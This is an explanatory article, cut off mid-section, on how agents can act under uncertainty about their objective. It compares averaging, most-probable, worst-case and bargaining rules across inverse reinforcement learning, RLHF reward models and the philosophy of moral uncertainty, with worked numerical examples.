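# How to act when the objective is uncertain: average, most probable, worst-case and bargained rewards

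## What does it mean to act under uncertainty about the objective?

Acting under uncertainty about the objective means deciding what to do without knowing which standard to judge the result by. A machine that has watched someone drive may find several objectives that could explain the driving, some giving more weight to speed and others to the passengers' comfort. A person choosing a meal may think that the suffering of fish probably does not count, without being sure. Both can assign probabilities to the possibilities, but the probabilities alone do not determine which action to take. Researchers in machine learning and moral philosophy have proposed much the same rules for choosing one: average the candidate objectives, follow the most probable one, guard against the worst case, or treat the candidates as parties to a negotiation.

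### Why behaviour does not reveal a single reward

Machine learning usually formulates the problem using a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts over many steps. The model has a set of world states and a set of actions. It also gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action (this is what "Markov" refers to). A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which the agent takes action a in state s and reaches state s′. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in every state, or the probability that it takes each one.

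To score a policy, one adds up the rewards along the trajectory it produces, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

This total is called the return. Because chance affects where the agent ends up, the value of a policy is its expected return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. R is the only part of the model that defines what is worth doing.

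Engineers often cannot write down R for a task such as driving, so they infer it from an expert's demonstrations or from a person's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Inferring it from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) called the key difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so no behaviour can rule it out. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. This is a sensible way to choose among them, but it adds no evidence about what the expert wanted.

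More data does not solve this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains unknown even with unlimited data, and two kinds of change to a reward function account for most of it. The first is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. When the discounted rewards are summed along a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does. Potential shaping therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even though the rewards for individual steps may look completely different.

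The other change spreads reward differently over the states an action may lead to. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal chance. One reward function gives 4 for landing in X and 0 for Y, another gives 2 for either, and a third gives −100 for X and 104 for Y. The average is 2 each time, so an expert has the same reason to take the action under all three. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. They proved that two reward functions produce the same policy in a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who takes better actions more often than worse ones by a fixed formula, if and only if the functions differ by S′-redistribution and potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result. An expert who never errs reveals less about the reward, since doubling every reward, for example, also leaves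 optimal behaviour unchanged.

Oddly, noisy comparisons also carry more information than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If a person mislabels pairs more often when the two behaviours are close in value, the error rate measures the size of the gap, whereas perfect labels reveal only the order. This advantage depends on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and real people's errors are unlikely to have that form.

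The ambiguity of most data sources does no harm if the agent only needs an optimal policy for the environment it learned in, because the compatible reward functions agree on what to do there. They can disagree when the environment changes. Suppose that the action above now leads to X nine times in ten. The three reward functions, which no demonstration could tell apart, now give averages of 3.6, 2 and −79.6. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version: wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly will assign it. That theorem requires the reward to depend on where a step ends. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use rewards that depend only on the state and the action, and still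 face a "feasible set" of compatible reward functions that recommend different policies in a new environment. They argue that, without further information, choosing which policy to deploy requires a decision criterion, and they sort existing methods by the criterion each adopts. Some methods use an arbitrary compatible reward function, with no guarantee that it is the right one, some minimise the largest possible shortfall over the set, and some minimise the average shortfall.

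An average needs weights, and here probability comes in. An agent's credence in a candidate objective is the probability it gives to that candidate being the right one. The posterior is the distribution of credence after the evidence has come in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R)

The last factor is the prior, the credence before any evidence. If two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, the middle factor is the same for both, so their relative odds in the posterior are the same as in the prior, however much data there is. No prior is obviously neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that even spreading probability evenly over all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others to be the one the expert demonstrates.

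### Doubt about facts and doubt about value

Philosophers arrive at a range of candidate objectives by argument instead of data. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but she doesn't know whether she has a duty to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

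They give three reasons why thoughtful people should stay in Alice's position on contested questions. First, ethics is hard, and a single mistake in weighing arguments and intuitions can overturn a whole view. Second, equally intelligent and well-read people disagree. Third, people are overconfident. In the cited psychological studies, subjects who say they are 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, which basic moral questions don't have, so applying the figure to ethics means inferring from how people behave elsewhere. That inference seems fair, but the argument from disagreement is probably stronger because it doesn't depend on it.

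Alice's doubt differs from the more familiar doubt about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates doubt about facts with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, must treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for A. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain that either B or C would be better.

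The example shows that the best choice under uncertainty can be one that no hypothesis ranks first, which counts against simply asking what is most likely to be right. Jill is unsure which outcome will follow, but she has a single scale for measuring every outcome. Alice is unsure about the scale itself. In a Markov decision process, Jill's doubt would be about the transition probabilities and Alice's about the reward function. A modeller can treat Alice's kind of doubt as Jill's by making the identity of the right reward function one more unobserved fact about the world, as much of the technical work does. This assumes that the numbers under one candidate reward function can be compared on a common scale with the numbers under another.

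Some philosophers deny that a person's credences in moral theories affect what she ought to do. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts. Brian Weatherson argues that a person who hedges between moral theories cares about rightness as such, when she should care about the people and animals her actions affect. Elizabeth Harman argues that if a person's moral beliefs determined what she ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and Harman holds that it does not.

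MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with the case of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but also finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one of these views and worse on neither. If Jane orders the foie gras, something seems to have gone wrong with her decision, whichever view is true, and externalism cannot easily explain what. There is also a practical difficulty that seems decisive for an artificial agent. A program that holds only a posterior cannot carry out the instruction "maximise the true reward". Its designer has to choose a rule for acting on the posterior, or the rule will be set by accident.

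### Four options, four answers

An invented example shows how much an agent's choice depends on its decision rule. The agent has four options, A to D, and three candidate objectives, R1 to R3. The options may be single acts or whole policies, and their scores under each objective may be expected returns or strengths of moral reasons. For now, suppose that the scores share one scale.

| Option | R1 (credence 0.5) | R2 (credence 0.3) | R3 (credence 0.2) | Average | Lowest value |
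|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 30 | 8.6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the most probable objective looks only at the R1 column and picks A. It would still pick A if A scored −1,000 under both other objectives, even though the chance that one of those two is right equals the chance that R1 is right.

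An agent that maximises the average picks B. B's average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8.6, and 6 of those 8.6 points come from R3, the least probable candidate. Giving R3 this much influence is right if the stakes under R3 really are that high. But if the 30 reflects only the units in which someone happened to write R3 down, the agent's choice is arbitrary, since halving the R3 column would be enough to change it to D.

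Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses C, whose value never falls below 3. Like Jill's drug A, C is not the best option under any hypothesis. But drug A gives up 10 points out of 100 for safety, while C gives up most of the available value under every candidate. The rule also ignores credence, so the agent would still choose C with R1 at 98% and the others at 1% each. This choice depends on the agent not being allowed to use lotteries. A fair coin toss between B and D has expected values of 5.5, 4.5 and 16 under the three objectives, so even its lowest expected value is higher than C's lowest value.

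A Nash bargain treats the objectives as negotiators who all get 0 if they fail to agree. If bargaining power is proportional to credence and the choice is again limited to the four options as they stand, the bargain selects D. D scores well under R1 and R2, which together have 80% of the credence, and slightly above 0 under R3.

All four rules start from the same table. Learning more about the options would not make the rules agree, and estimating the credences more carefully might not either, so an agent that has done its inference perfectly still has to choose a rule.

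### Two vocabularies for one problem

Readers of either literature would recognize the table but name its parts differently. Moral philosophers call a number in it the choiceworthiness of an option, which MacAskill and colleagues define as the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given theory. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, combine the two vocabularies. They write each theory's choiceworthiness as a function W of state and action, like a reward function. They then define each theory's expected discounted sum of future choiceworthiness, which has the same form as an expected return, and give each theory a credence, with the credences summing to one.

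The rules also have counterparts in moral uncertainty. Averaging corresponds to "maximising expected choiceworthiness" (MEC), which chooses the option with the highest average choiceworthiness. Using the most probable reward corresponds to "My Favourite Theory", which follows the most credible theory. Bargaining corresponds to the moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. Bostrom (2009) sketched the parliament as "a kind of metaphor", and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) later worked it out.

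| Reward inference | Moral philosophy | Shared form |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reward function | Moral theory with a choiceworthiness function | Gives each option a number |
| Posterior probability | Credence in a theory | Gives each candidate a weight |
| Planning with the posterior mean reward | Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) | Takes the highest weighted average |
| Planning with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward | My Favourite Theory | Follows the candidate with the most weight |
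| Bargaining over rewards | Moral parliament | Seeks a compromise among the candidates |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenist theologians in the seventeenth century held a rougher version of the worst-case rule: one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Under both their rule and maximin, it doesn't matter how small that probability is, but only maximin takes into account how bad the act would be.

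*Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, an introduction to the philosophical side of the problem, gives the example of Devon, who must choose between a fish curry and a tofu curry. He has 25% credence in a theory that counts the suffering of fish and 75% in one that gives it no weight. The fish curry scores −90 on the first theory and 10 on the second, while the tofu curry scores 5 on both. The two theories agree about every fact, including how much the fish suffer. My Favourite Theory recommends the fish curry, which scores higher on the more probable theory. MEC recommends the tofu curry, because the fish curry's average score is only 0.25 × (−90) + 0.75 × 10 = −15. The same calculations apply to uncertain rewards, where My Favourite Theory corresponds to using the MAP reward and MEC to using the posterior mean reward.

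But the pairing is formal. The two literatures perform the same operations on arrays of numbers, but the numbers may not mean the same thing or deserve the same trust. A posterior over reward functions changes as observations arrive, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman set the credences in advance and hold them fixed. Devon's two theories are easy to compare because both count human pleasure at the same rate. Other theories may share no common unit, and some have no quantities at all: a Kantian may hold that lying and murder are both forbidden without saying how many times worse one is than the other. Reward functions are numerical by construction, so an average always exists, but it may not be meaningful. The bargaining row is the loosest match, since a parliament that trades votes may not reach the outcome given by Nash's formula. Later sections test how far each pairing holds, beginning with the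 average, where the mathematics is cleanest.

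## Why does planning with the average reward maximise expected value?

An agent can maximise expected value across candidate reward functions by averaging them and planning once with the result, the posterior mean reward. This takes less computation than scoring every policy under every candidate, averaging each policy's scores, and comparing the results. Both methods select the same policy because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights do not depend on which reward function is right.

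### The proof

Take any policy π and count how often it uses each action in each state, discounting later visits:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

This count is the policy's occupancy. It depends on the policy, the starting state and the transition probabilities, but not on the reward. The value of the policy is the occupancy multiplied by the reward, summed over all pairs of states and actions:

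V(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s, a) is its average over the possible next states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) writes the same formula as the product of a vector of rewards and a vector of occupancies.

Now suppose the candidates R₁, R₂, … have credences p₁, p₂, …, and write R̄ for the mean reward Σ pᵢRᵢ. The policy's expected value is

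Σ pᵢ V(π, Rᵢ) = Σ pᵢ Σ μ(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a) Σ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a) = V(π, R̄)

The middle step only changes the order of addition. Since the equation holds for every policy, the policy with the highest value under R̄ also has the highest expected value over the candidates.

In a small invented example, the two methods give the same result. A robot starts in room 1, where it can stay or move to room 2. Once it moves, it cannot return. The discount factor is 0.9.

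| Step | First candidate (credence 0.6) | Second candidate (credence 0.4) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in room 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Move to room 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in room 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

If the robot always stays in room 1, its occupancy there is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it moves at once, its occupancy is 1 for the move and 9 for staying in room 2. Staying in room 1 scores 10 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, while moving scores 0 and 18. The average score is therefore 0.6 × 10 = 6 for staying and 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 for moving. Planning with the mean reward gives the same values, 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the robot should move.

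The same policy also minimises expected shortfall. Write V*(R) for the best value any policy can reach under R. The expected shortfall of π is

Σ pᵢ [V*(Rᵢ) − V(π, Rᵢ)] = Σ pᵢ V*(Rᵢ) − V(π, R̄)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises V(π, R̄) also minimises the average shortfall. In the four-option example, an agent that knew the right objective would score 10, 7 or 30, with a probability-weighted average of 13.1. Option B's average shortfall is 4.5, D's is 7.1, A's is 8.1 and C's is 10.1. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest shortfall, regardless of how likely it is.

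### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), connected this result to learning from an expert. In their model, the expert's probability of choosing action a in state s is proportional to exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)), where Q\* is the best return available after taking that action and α represents confidence in the expert's skill. The product of these probabilities over all observed choices is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. They proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss.

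They state their theorem a little too strongly. They combine the policy's shortfalls from every possible starting state into a single loss, either by adding them or with some other norm, such as taking the largest. They say that the mean-reward policy is best for every such norm. But their proof shows that it minimises the expected shortfall from each starting state separately, which is enough to prove the theorem only when the shortfalls are added or there is just one starting state.

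Planning with the average reward does not always minimise the expected value of the largest loss across starting states. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely, and there are two unconnected starting states with two actions each. In the first state, action a loses 10 under the first candidate and action b loses 11 under the second. In the second state, action c loses 10 under the second candidate and action d loses 11 under the first. Each action loses nothing under the other candidate. The mean-reward policy picks a and c, so its largest loss is 10 whichever candidate is right. Picking a and d gives a largest loss of 11 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, which averages 5.5. This matters little in practice, since an agent usually has one starting state or a known distribution over several, and the linear argument covers both cases.

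The posterior mean rarely has a convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir estimated it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions and spends more time where the posterior is high. To save computation, it keeps the optimal policy for the current reward function and adjusts it when a step makes it no longer optimal. They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. One stopped learning shortly before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Under the true reward, the Bayesian policies came closer to optimal than those from Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. This is good evidence for modelling the expert's mistakes but weaker evidence for averaging, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

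Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the exponential model of the expert an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. They put a probability distribution over the expert's skill as well as over the reward. The linearity proof holds for any posterior, so it doesn't depend on which model of the expert is used. But if that model is wrong, the mean reward will usually be wrong too. The next section uses a chain of five states to examine whether the mean resembles anything the expert might have wanted.

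### What the proof assumes

The algebra needs very little, but several assumptions enter with the formula for V.

**Value is a discounted sum of rewards.** Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention an agent that collects gold coins in a maze and whose utility is the logarithm of the number it carries out. No fixed reward per coin reproduces that utility. Averaging still works if the agent averages the utilities of whole trajectories instead of the rewards for single steps.

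**The credences do not depend on how the world works or on what the agent does.** This condition fails if, for example, a door always opens when the prize behind it is worth 10 and never opens when the prize is worth 0. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected gain from trying the door is 5. An agent that separately averages the prize to 5 and the chance of opening to one half will calculate 2.5. The occupancy varies with the candidate reward, so the agent cannot factor it out of the sum. The same problem arises if the agent's actions change the credences.

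**This result assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the objective.** If evidence will arrive later, a policy that responds to it can achieve a higher expected value than any policy that treats the current mean as final. Asking a question can therefore be worthwhile even if it reduces immediate reward. The agent can still average, but it has to recompute the mean after each observation and account for these future updates when it plans.

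**The candidates share a scale.** Changing the units of one candidate can change the choice, as halving the R3 column did in the four-option example. Only the relative scale matters. Adding potential shaping to one candidate adds a smaller amount of it to the mean, which shifts the value of every policy equally and leaves the choice unchanged. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring that rewards are never negative and sum to one over all states and actions. This convention makes shortfalls comparable, but it isn't evidence of what the expert cares about.

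**The agent is indifferent to risk over objectives.** It must accept a large loss under one candidate in exchange for a slightly larger gain under another that is equally likely. If the robot instead averaged the square roots of its values, which penalises low scores, staying would get 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.90 and moving would get 0.4 × √18 ≈ 1.70, so the order would reverse. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis build on the expected utility hypothesis, under which a person prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. This supports averaging over outcomes when the utility function is known. Treating uncertainty about the utility function itself as another such gamble requires a further argument.

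### Acting as if certain

When these assumptions hold, an agent that is very uncertain about the objective acts exactly like one that is certain of R̄. Suppose one agent thinks a step is equally likely to be worth −100 or 104, while another is sure it is worth 2. If they agree about everything else, they will choose the same policies.

R̄ may also be a reward function that the agent is sure is wrong. The robot gives zero probability to staying in room 1 being worth 0.6 and staying in room 2 being worth 0.8, yet it acts as though it believed this. So a designer who wants a machine to be cautious, or to defer to people when it is unsure, must do more than give it a distribution over objectives and tell it to maximise the average. The designer must also break one of the assumptions, for example by giving the machine a chance to learn more or making it averse to bad outcomes. The same applies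 to averaging the scores of several reward models, which a later section tests.

### Why measured regret changes

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay by Vanessa Kosoy, is about agents that care about things they do not directly observe, such as a donor who never meets the people the money helps. Kosoy notes that averaging the unseen reward, by replacing it with its expected value given everything the agent has observed so far, keeps every policy's expected utility the same but changes its Bayesian regret.

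Bayesian regret is the difference in expected utility between the agent and a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. With the original rewards, the reference agent knows which reward function is right. After averaging, it still knows how the world works but has to use the averaged reward, as if it did not know the true one, so the benchmark is easier to meet.

Kosoy gives an example with two hypotheses that favour different actions and that no observation can distinguish. The hypotheses are equally likely, and the right action earns 1 per step and the wrong one 0. Any policy earns 0.5 per step on average, while a reference agent that knows the truth earns 1, so the regret is 0.5 per step for ever. Under the averaged reward, both actions are worth 0.5, so the reference agent also earns 0.5 and the regret is zero. The agent's behaviour and expected utility are the same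 either way.

With fixed credences, the two measures can be written side by side:

Regret with the original rewards = Σ pᵢ V\*(Rᵢ) − V(π, R̄)

Regret with the averaged reward = V\*(R̄) − V(π, R̄)

A policy's expected regret and its regret under the average reward differ by Σ pᵢ V\*(Rᵢ) − V\*(R̄), which doesn't depend on the policy. This difference can't be negative, since choosing the best policy separately for each candidate reward is at least as good as choosing one policy for all of them. For the robot, it is 13.2 − 7.2 = 6. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's regret doesn't change their order, so the same policy is best under both.

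The difference matters for anyone who uses regret to judge whether an agent is learning. In Kosoy's example, a regret of zero would suggest that the agent had mastered a task about which it can learn nothing. Kosoy therefore keeps the unseen reward in the analysis and proves a regret bound for rewards that the agent could estimate by some experiment within a limited expected time. Averaging may also make planning much slower, because the averaged reward can depend on the whole history of observations.

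### Where the weights come from

The proof takes the credences as given, but an agent that must transfer an expert's behaviour to a new environment may have no knowledge to base them on. Lazzati and Metelli study that case, and also allow for a limit on some cost the agent can incur in the new environment.

Lazzati and Metelli call the three kinds of method in the first section "best-case" (plan with any compatible reward function), "worst-case" and "on-average". Worst-case methods need a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one the largest shortfall can be infinite for every policy. It is unclear which limit to use, and the optimisation is generally hard to compute. They prefer on-average methods as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution.

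Their Proposition 4.5 is the linearity result in this setting. For any weighting w, the policy with the smallest weighted average shortfall is the optimal policy for the reward ∫ w(r) r dr, taken over the compatible reward functions. Dividing this reward by the total weight turns it into an average, or centroid, without changing which policy is best. The argument also holds under cost limits, because they only reduce the set of policies the agent may choose from, and the equation holds for each policy separately.

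That leaves the choice of w. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior between fixed limits for cases with no other information. The possible reward functions then fill a cube. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior favours some policies, using an example with two states and two actions in each. In state 1, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep it there. This gives four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would give each a probability of 1/4 of being optimal.

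Let the discount factor approach 1, so that the single reward for moving hardly matters. The policy that stays in state 1, and would take the first action in state 2, is optimal if

r(stay in 1) ≥ r(first action in 2) ≥ r(second action in 2)

Three independent draws from the same distribution fall in a particular order with probability 1/6, so this policy has that probability. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, it takes up a volume of 8/3 in a cube of volume 16, where an equal share would be 4. Under the prior, leaving state 1 is twice as likely to be right as staying, because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward and state 1 only one.

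It is debatable whether this is a bias. Having more options makes it more likely that one of them is good, so someone who really believed in the uniform prior should accept the result. But the example shows that a prior cannot be neutral about everything. A prior that treats all rewards alike may not treat all policies alike, and the designer has to decide which kind of neutrality to give up. The bias disappears on average if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random and the expert is optimal, but it persists for the two kinds of noisy expert studied.

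Lazzati and Metelli choose a prior that is neutral between policies. They replace the cube with the set of reward functions that keep both the best value available from each state and the amount each action falls short of the best action there within limits. A uniform prior over this set gives every deterministic policy the same probability of being the one an optimal expert demonstrates. The prior therefore depends on the environment and on the model of the expert, which would be strange if it were a real belief about what the expert wants. They say that they use it as a mathematical tool and do not assume that the expert's reward was drawn from it. They also show that the prior can fail to be neutral in the new environment, where the agent has to act.

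### What the average reward rewards

With these priors, the centroid has a simple formula for each of three models of the expert, up to a change of scale:

| Model of the expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 if the expert takes a in s, 0 if the expert takes another action there, and 1 divided by the number of actions if the expert never visits s |
| Maximum causal entropy (trades reward against keeping choices random) | log π(a given s) |
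| Boltzmann-rational (the model in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) | log π(a given s) − log of the probability of the expert's most frequent action in s |

π(a given s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state and takes every action with at least some minimum probability. If the expert goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, the maximum-entropy centroid gives −0.22 to left and −1.61 to right, while the Boltzmann centroid gives 0 and −1.39.

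The formulas are short because most of the ambiguity cancels in the average. For both noisy experts, every compatible reward function is a fixed term determined by the expert's choice probabilities, plus a potential-shaping term that those probabilities don't determine. The prior is symmetric between positive and negative shaping, so the shaping term averages to zero, leaving only the fixed term. An agent can estimate the fixed term by counting the expert's choices, without a model of the environment.

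Planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward in the environment where the expert acted, provided the model of the expert is right. In a new environment, the policy it gives may not be optimal. Under the Boltzmann centroid, the expert's favourite action in each state earns 0 and all other actions earn less. If the expert visited every state and there are no cost limits, the best policy under this reward is to take the expert's favourite action in every state, whatever that action now does. The same holds for the always-optimal expert. For example, if someone swapped the left and right controls, the agent would press the button the expert pressed and go the wrong way.

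This is consistent with the theorem, because copying is best on average under that prior. The prior assigns no extra probability to simple goals such as "reach this square", which most people would infer from watching. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers had found that the maximum-entropy formula can cause errors in new environments, and had therefore added assumptions about the reward.

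Their simulations show the same tendency to copy. They used a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put. The new environment reversed the directions and, in some runs, closed off certain squares. They compared the centroid policy with a "mimic" policy, whose occupancy in the new environment is as close as possible to the expert's in the old one. Both policies directed the agent towards squares the expert had visited and repeated the expert's actions there, but the mimic policy gave priority to the squares where the expert had spent most time, while the centroid policy gave all visited squares equal weight. With an obstacle in the way and a discount factor of 0.9, the mimic policy went round it and the centroid policy went to nearer squares instead. At 0.99, the centroid policy also went round the obstacle.

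Two simpler methods looked worse. One copied the expert's choices and acted at random on unfamiliar squares, which could produce behaviour that made little sense. The other planned with an arbitrary compatible reward function, and its policy didn't much resemble the expert's. Lazzati and Metelli compared patterns of behaviour and did not score them against a hidden true reward, so these comparisons illustrate what the centroid does but don't measure how well it serves the expert. The centroid method also needs a table of all states and actions, which rules out most realistic problems for now.

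More varied evidence may help more than a better prior, because the result then depends less on the prior. Kim and colleagues combined demonstrations from several imperfect experts, keeping only reward functions under which each expert was within a stated distance of optimal. In one test, a 20 by 20 grid had 20 hidden shortcuts, and each expert knew one. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. As the number of experts rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward function to all the demonstrations, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues picked the remaining reward function that most favoured the experts over a poor baseline policy, rather than averaging over all that remained, so the gain came from a smaller set of candidates and a different way of choosing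 among them.

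## When does acting on the most probable reward go wrong, and when does it help?

Acting on the most probable reward goes wrong when a less probable candidate has far more at stake, or when the peak of the posterior is a poor guide to the rest of it. It can help when the posterior is too expensive to average, or when its peak is more trustworthy than its bulk. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward is

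R_MAP = argmax P(R | data) = argmax [log P(data | R) + log P(R)]

where "argmax" means the R that makes the expression largest. For a short list of candidates, P(R | data) is a probability. For a continuous range of reward functions it is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and much of the trouble with MAP comes from that difference.

Under MAP, the robot in the last section would stay in room 1, for an expected value of 6 instead of 7.2. If the posterior is right and the agent can compute both policies, MAP can at best tie with the policy for the mean reward, which has the highest expected value. So MAP can help only when the posterior is wrong or hard to compute, or when the task's aim isn't expected value.

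### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually act on a most probable reward already. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard process. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers while keeping it close to where it started. The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

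P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If people preferred A in 8 comparisons out of 10, the best-fitting value of r(A) − r(B) is ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39.

A flat prior gives every reward function the same P(R), so the last term in the MAP formula is constant and MAP estimation reduces to maximum likelihood. An ordinary reward model is trained by maximum likelihood, so it is the MAP estimate under a flat prior, or as close to it as training gets. Many developers also penalise large network weights, which amounts to a Gaussian prior on the weights, centred on zero. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) accordingly treats the standard fine-tuned reward model as a MAP estimate.

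A flat prior can let the estimated gap between two answers' scores grow without limit. If people preferred A to B three times out of three, a larger gap always fits better, so only a non-flat prior or stopping training early keeps the estimate finite. The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score changes no predicted choice. With a flat prior, the posterior then has a ridge of equally good reward functions instead of one peak, but this does no harm because they all rank the answers the same way.

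With enough comparisons, the difference between mean and mode may stop mattering. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) notes that in the classical setting the fitted model converges to people's true preference probabilities. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the total squared error in the score gaps by a quantity that doesn't grow with the number of comparisons, so the average error per comparison shrinks as data accumulates. But the bound covers the pairs in the training data, and reinforcement learning searches for answers with unusually high scores, which may be unlike any that people compared. The posterior can stay wide for those answers, and a single fitted reward model doesn't show that uncertainty.

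### Choi and Kim's case for MAP

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) gives the main argument for preferring the mode. The posterior mean averages over every reward function, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour would have been a mistake. Enough of these can shift the mean to a reward function that favours behaviour the expert never showed. MAP inference avoids this by using only the most probable reward function. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the argument.

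The example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. The first of two actions moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. The second always sends it back to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in the three between, so the best policy is to take the first action in every state. The learner sees the expert do this in all five states. It already knows that the middle three rewards are 0 and has to estimate the other two, which lie between 0 and 1.

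Planning with the posterior mean reward produces the wrong policy. The agent chooses the returning action in the first state, so it stays there forever. Planning with the most probable (MAP) reward recovers the expert's policy. With a uniform prior, planning with the mean also sends the agent back from the second state, while planning with the MAP reward still recovers the expert's policy.

To measure the mistake, suppose that a step off either end of the row leaves the agent in place. An agent that starts in the first state and follows the expert's policy then spends a discounted 2.74 steps there and 1.87 in the last state, for a true value of about 2.14. Staying in the first state is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. The expert's policy is best only if the first reward is less than about 0.26 times the last, and the posterior mean puts this ratio above that threshold.

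### Why the mean lost in the chain

Choi and Kim gave the two unknown rewards Gaussian priors with means of 0.1 and 1, but also restricted the rewards to the range from 0 to 1. With a variance of 1, cutting the Gaussians off at those limits moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the two ends of the chain start out with almost equal expected rewards. Choi and Kim remark that the posterior mean fails although the prior mean equals the true reward, but the two are equal only before the cutoff.

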